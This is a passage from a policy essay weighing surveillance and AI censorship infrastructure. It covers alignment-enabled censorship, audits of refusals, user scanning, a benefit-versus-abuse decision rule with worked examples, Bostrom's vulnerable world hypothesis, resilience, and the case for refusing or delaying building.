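Alignment methods can let a government censor with less harm to its economy. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that censorship is far older than language models and that a government can ban a model it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban deprives the country of a useful product, while alignment methods can give it an assistant that writes good software and avoids forbidden history. Refusals are also harder to track than older forms of censorship. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal.

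The same methods can protect people from governments, since monitoring an AI's users can expose a government's attempts to silence its critics. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement.

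A model trained to obey every instruction would be very useful to a government that wants to control people. But training the model to refuse some instructions protects people mainly from its users, because the developer can train the refusals away. An account ban from a company such as OpenAI wouldn't affect a police force that runs its own model.

Musk's company apparently needed only a system prompt to change Grok's politics, but alignment research still seems to matter here, because system prompts work only when earlier training has taught a model to follow instructions. This kind of control can also be crude. Musk presumably did not want a chatbot that praised Hitler, and a more precise method might have changed its politics without causing a scandal. Better alignment methods could therefore make manipulation harder to notice, even if it was already possible without them.

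This risk is a reason for concern about the research, but a fairly weak reason to stop it. Ball and Hackemann don't want to stop it, citing suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the danger of autonomous systems that nobody can trust. Developers would also continue the work without academic researchers, because customers want models that follow instructions.

### Competing models, audits and published instructions

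Ball and Hackemann want many competing models because they think no single model can be neutral. As with newspapers, readers are safer with several biased sources than with one. This works where people are free to switch. Someone in Ohio who dislikes Grok's politics can use another chatbot, but most foreign chatbots aren't legally available in Shanghai. Competition can also spread censorship, because a developer that sells in many countries may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid maintaining separate versions.

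Downloadable models help somewhat more. People who run one on their own computer don't send their conversations to a company that could scan them, and skilled users can retrain the model to remove political refusals. But someone planning a murder gets the same privacy, and every copy of the model keeps any restrictions built into its weights until somebody removes them.

Independent audits look more promising, partly because they don't need the developer's cooperation. Anyone with access to a model can change the city names in a request and compare the answers, as Liu and colleagues did. Auditors would need to test several languages and count evasive answers as well as refusals. Slanted answers are harder to measure because people disagree about what an unslanted answer would be. Audits are also dual-use. China's tens of thousands of test questions check whether models follow the party's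 line, and a censor could use a public list of subjects that models still discuss freely to decide what to block next.

Publishing system prompts and written principles would take developers very little effort. It would probably have exposed the instruction behind Grok's "politically incorrect" answers sooner, if the company had published the prompt it was really using. Outsiders would still not know which pages a developer had filtered out of the training data or how it had instructed the people comparing answers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about training to the authorities, but that offers no protection when the authorities themselves demand censorship.

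The most useful disclosure about scanning users would be the categories that the tools search for, along with the number of people flagged, reviewed and referred to the police in each category and country. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referrals by country. It could reasonably keep its exact thresholds secret so that dangerous people can't stay just below them. The categories are much less sensitive, and publishing them would make it harder to quietly add a political one.

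## When is the infrastructure worth building despite the risk?

The scanning tools that led the FBI to a man planning to murder his former girlfriend could also find a government's critics. Most people would not give them up for that reason alone, but few would accept every tool that might catch a murderer. Anyone deciding whether to build such a system needs a way to compare the good it will do with the harm somebody might later do with it.

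### A rule for deciding

One simple rule is to build the system if

benefit > harm of abuse × (chance of abuse with the system − chance without it)

The benefit is what the restricted use achieves, after costs, compared with the next-best way of doing the job. The chances of abuse with and without the system both cover its whole working life, because a small yearly risk adds up. Subtracting the chance without the system from the chance with it addresses the objection that abusers would find another way, since only the added risk counts against the system.

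Suppose abuse would do 100 units of harm, and has a 10% chance of happening with the system and a 6% chance without it. Building the system then adds 4 units of expected harm, so it is worth building only if the benefit is more than 4 units. The units can be lives, money or anything else, as long as benefit and harm are measured in the same ones.

| Case | Chance with the system | Chance without it | Harm | Benefit must exceed |
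|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 6% | 100 | 4 |
| Abuse almost as likely without the system | 10% | 9% | 100 | 1 |
| Abuse impossible without the system | 10% | 0% | 100 | 10 |
| Better safeguards | 8% | 6% | 100 | 2 |
| Worse abuse | 10% | 6% | 1,000 | 40 |

An error in the estimated harm changes the required benefit by the same proportion, but an error in either probability can change it much more, because the rule depends on the small gap between the two probabilities. Raising the 10% probability by a fifth, to 12%, raises the required benefit by half, from 4 units to 6. If each probability could be wrong by two points in either direction, the gap could be anything from zero to eight points. Two careful analysts with similar estimates could then disagree about whether to build a system worth 5 units.

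The rule also assumes that abuse is equally harmful with or without the system. But abuse without good data may kill fewer people, as Seltzer and Anderson argued. If abuse does 100 units of harm with the system and 60 without it, the required benefit in the original example rises from 4 units to 6.4 (10% of 100, minus 6% of 60). Even if a government were 10% likely to abuse people either way, the system would still have to provide more than 4 units of benefit. So the system can add harm even when an abuser would have gone ahead without it.

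### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

The risk of misuse is hard to estimate. Nobody can observe the same country with and without a camera network, and there is no general base rate of misuse. The risk also depends on governments not yet elected. The agency that wants the system often knows the most about it, but has an obvious reason to prefer a low estimate.

Ordinary people also disagree about how much risk such infrastructure adds. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on a technology that turns fibre-optic cables into long lines of vibration sensors. Some members thought it would add to a growing danger of surveillance and become much harder to control once it was embedded. Others, especially in London, thought it added nothing particularly new to the surveillance that already exists.

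Both groups could be right about their own surroundings, because a new sensor probably adds less in a city already full of cameras. But the second group's reasoning can mislead when systems are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose any one of three systems raises the chance of abuse by 1 percentage point, any two raise it by 2, and all three raise it by 10, because together they can identify and follow anybody. Each system provides 2 units of benefit, and abuse would do 100 units of harm. The first two systems are worth building. The third is not, because it adds 8 percentage points, but an official who assesses it in isolation will count only 1 and approve it.

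Irreversible harms make the rule even harder to apply. A society can correct a misjudgment of an ordinary risk, but not one that leaves it with a government nobody can remove. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a lasting regime of that kind, sustained by AI surveillance, would count as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition. If the harm from such a regime is set at a million units, raising its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point adds 100 units of expected harm. The decision then depends on a change in probability that nobody can distinguish from zero. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help, because that would rule out every system that carried any risk at all, even a census.

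A society has good reason to demand a wide margin of benefit over risk before it builds, because it can usually build later but can't always undo what it has built. This doesn't always rule out building now, because the disaster that a system is meant to prevent may also be irreversible.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance on standby

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Banning nuclear physics would fail, because the secret would leak or somebody else would rediscover it, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far nobody has drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

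Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. Today states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught.

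Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one in a million people are like this, which would now be over 8,000 people. Punishment does not deter them, so the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they act, which means watching everybody. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

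A government could not build this infrastructure in an emergency, because it would take many years. There might be only hours or days of warning if, for example, a blogger worked out how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and keeping most of it on standby, which would make the system almost entirely capability overhang.

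Bostrom warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone else more guarded. He calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open how well this would work in practice and doesn't say whether the system should be built overall.

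If devastation and permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the system is worth building only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. A system that cut the chance of devastation from 3% to 1% but raised the chance of tyranny from 6% to 10% would not be worth building. Someone who thought tyranny half as bad as devastation would consider its benefit and harm equal.

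Critics doubt that the danger is so large. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. If one person in a billion wanted to cause a global catastrophe, there would be about eight such people, and ordinary detectives might catch them if the weapon took months to make.

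Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. His best reply to doubters is that the evidence doesn't justify confidence that it is false, and that a society that guesses wrong may not get a second chance. This is a strong argument for taking the danger seriously, but a weaker one for the tags. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would not stop an unforeseen weapon made from household materials, but it would leave a far smaller overhang.

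### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would rather make society better able to withstand an attack than try to keep dangerous tools from everyone who might misuse them. They made resilience their main approach to catastrophic AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They defend it further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary restrictions.

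An intervention can be considered more extraordinary if it acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep a dangerous ability scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, first on downloadable models, then on access to hosted ones, and perhaps on what researchers may publish. One cheaper training method could still make all of these restrictions ineffective. In June 2026, after they made this argument, the government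 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That fits their warning about escalating powers, but it is only one case.

Software security is Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of the alternative. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

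Much of this resilience work leaves no overhang. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software gives nobody a new way to watch its patients. Screening DNA orders does create records, but a list of gene sequences reveals little about a customer's politics. Resilience also reduces the added benefit of surveillance. If monitoring would prevent 5 units of harm from cyberattacks, but better-defended computers would already prevent 3 of them, monitoring prevents only 2 more and no longer passes the original test.

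The comparison is fair only if somebody funds the better defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, which needs many agencies and companies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They also accept that restrictions can give defenders time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said after a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

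Delay and resilience can work together. A three-month delay is valuable mainly if hospitals use it to repair their systems. Resilience also has limits, because some attacks may never have an adequate defence. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear explosion.

### The case for refusing to build

Some civil libertarians think that certain systems should be rejected without weighing their benefits against their risks. Schneier (2010), in *Wiretapping the Internet*, called it "bad civic hygiene" to build technologies that could someday help run a police state. The term fits this view because people practice hygiene, such as washing their hands, without first estimating the chance of infection.

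Schneier also gave a reason to think governments underestimate the harm. Once a company has built eavesdropping into a product for one government, other governments can demand the same access, because the technical work is done. An American official who estimates the chance of abuse only in the United States leaves out the risk to people who use the product in Iran or China.

Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger apply the argument to face recognition. *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) compares it to the Trojan horse, a threat people let in because it looks like a gift. A later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, calls a ban "the only appropriate response" and argues that even harmless uses start a process of normalisation. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes the same process more generally, as small losses of privacy that gradually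 condition a society to being watched. Cameras, for example, were once a snoop's tool, and now almost everyone carries one.

If that is right, the people doing the calculation judge harm differently as the technology changes. Someone who uses face recognition to board planes and unlock a phone may come to see street scanning as less harmful, and approve a system they would have rejected ten years earlier. A flat refusal to build protects against this shift, and against an agency that picks whichever probability gives the answer it wants.

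The citizens' panel provides some evidence for this. Surveillance provoked some of the members' strongest reactions, but some members treated its growth as inevitable, and the panel rarely made it a research priority. But normalisation is still a forecast, and people can get used to a technology without accepting every use of it.

Supporters of face recognition can reply that a ban gives up definite benefits to avoid a harm that may never come. The ban harms victims of crimes that the cameras would have helped to solve, and these victims may be no better represented in the debate than the people a future government might persecute. A later parliament can also repeal the ban.

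The last point weakens the case for refusing to build less than it seems to, because after repeal a government would still have to build the system, whereas it could switch on a dormant one at once. The case for refusing is strongest for systems that watch everyone, that officials could misuse unnoticed, and whose misuse might make a government impossible to remove. It is much weaker for a phone that recognises its owner and doesn't send the result to anyone.

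### Building early or building in a crisis

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the tools for slowing AI development to be ready before anyone needs them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

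Governments make mistakes when they build infrastructure in a hurry. In calmer times, lawmakers can hear objections and engineers can test the safeguards before anyone depends on the system. Singapore built its contact-tracing app during a pandemic, and the minister in charge overlooked a police power that already applied to the data. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency built a system for eavesdropping on calls and emails within the United States. According to Schneier, its analysts collected more than the rules allowed and spied on wives and girlfriends, as well as on Bill Clinton.

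The drawback of building early is that the system exists for longer, so more governments inherit it. Bostrom answers that a careful project might still reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a reckless one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. The chance of abuse would then be lower with the system than without it, so under the rule the system would be worth building even if it had no other benefit.

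That claim holds only if a crisis is likely enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carefully built system has a 6% chance of leading to abuse, while one built in a panic has a 20% chance but gets built only if a crisis comes. Building early is then safer if the chance of a crisis is above 30%. But a frightened government may also strip the safeguards from a system it already has. If a crisis doubled the early system's risk to 12%, building early would be safer only if the chance of a crisis were above about 43%.

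A system built during a crisis also has a natural end. Singapore could shut down its app because the emergency had passed, but a system kept ready for future emergencies has no obvious time to shut down.

A middle course is to do the slow work early and leave the installation until later. Engineers can design a chip and keep the design in the laboratory, and a government can negotiate an agreement, draft a law and train inspectors without installing any equipment. Whether that is enough depends on whether the warning would come early enough to complete the installation. Engineers can release a phone app in weeks or months, but Bostrom's tags would already have to be around people's necks when the warning came.

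### What a decision-maker should ask

Officials can't measure the probabilities well, but they can find out what makes them higher or lower. A narrower design may keep most of the benefit while adding less risk. The chance of abuse depends on who can widen the use, who would notice and who can refuse to help. A plan for dismantling the system limits how long the risk lasts. These questions separate two of Bostrom's proposals clearly:

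| Question | Monitored companies that make DNA to order | Tags for everyone, kept on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Does a narrower design exist? | Yes, checking orders only for dangerous sequences | Not one that also covers unforeseen weapons |
| Who can widen the use? | Whoever edits the list of sequences | Whoever controls the software that classifies behaviour |
| Who would notice? | Scientists whose orders the companies refuse | Possibly nobody outside the system |
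| Who can refuse? | The companies and their staff | The officers, unless software replaces them |
| How would it end? | The companies stop checking and delete their records | A government gives up its most powerful tool |

Anyone who proposes a system should also have to assess a narrower version. Suppose the full system in the original example has a benefit of 5 units and an expected harm of 4, which leaves 1. A narrower version has a benefit of only 4 units but lowers the chance of abuse from 10% to 7%. If abuse would do the same harm in either case, the expected harm falls to 2.8 units, which leaves 1.2, so the narrower version is the better choice even though it does less.

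The questions about people need specific answers. If an engineer can change the target list without Parliament's approval, it isn't enough to say that Parliament would have to approve any change. One useful test is to suppose that an official adds a journalist's name tonight, and work out who would find out, how soon, and whether that person could do anything about it. The power to refuse also has to be hard to take away. The lawyer who reviewed ICE's requests for tax records lost that power when Treasury officials sent the next request to a colleague.

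The system needs a dismantling plan before it is built, with a date, a budget and somebody outside the agency who will check that the data is gone. By the time anyone wants to switch the system off, the people who run it will have jobs to protect and a list of cases it helped to solve. If its designers can't explain how a government would remove it, they should assume that governments they would never have trusted with it will inherit it.
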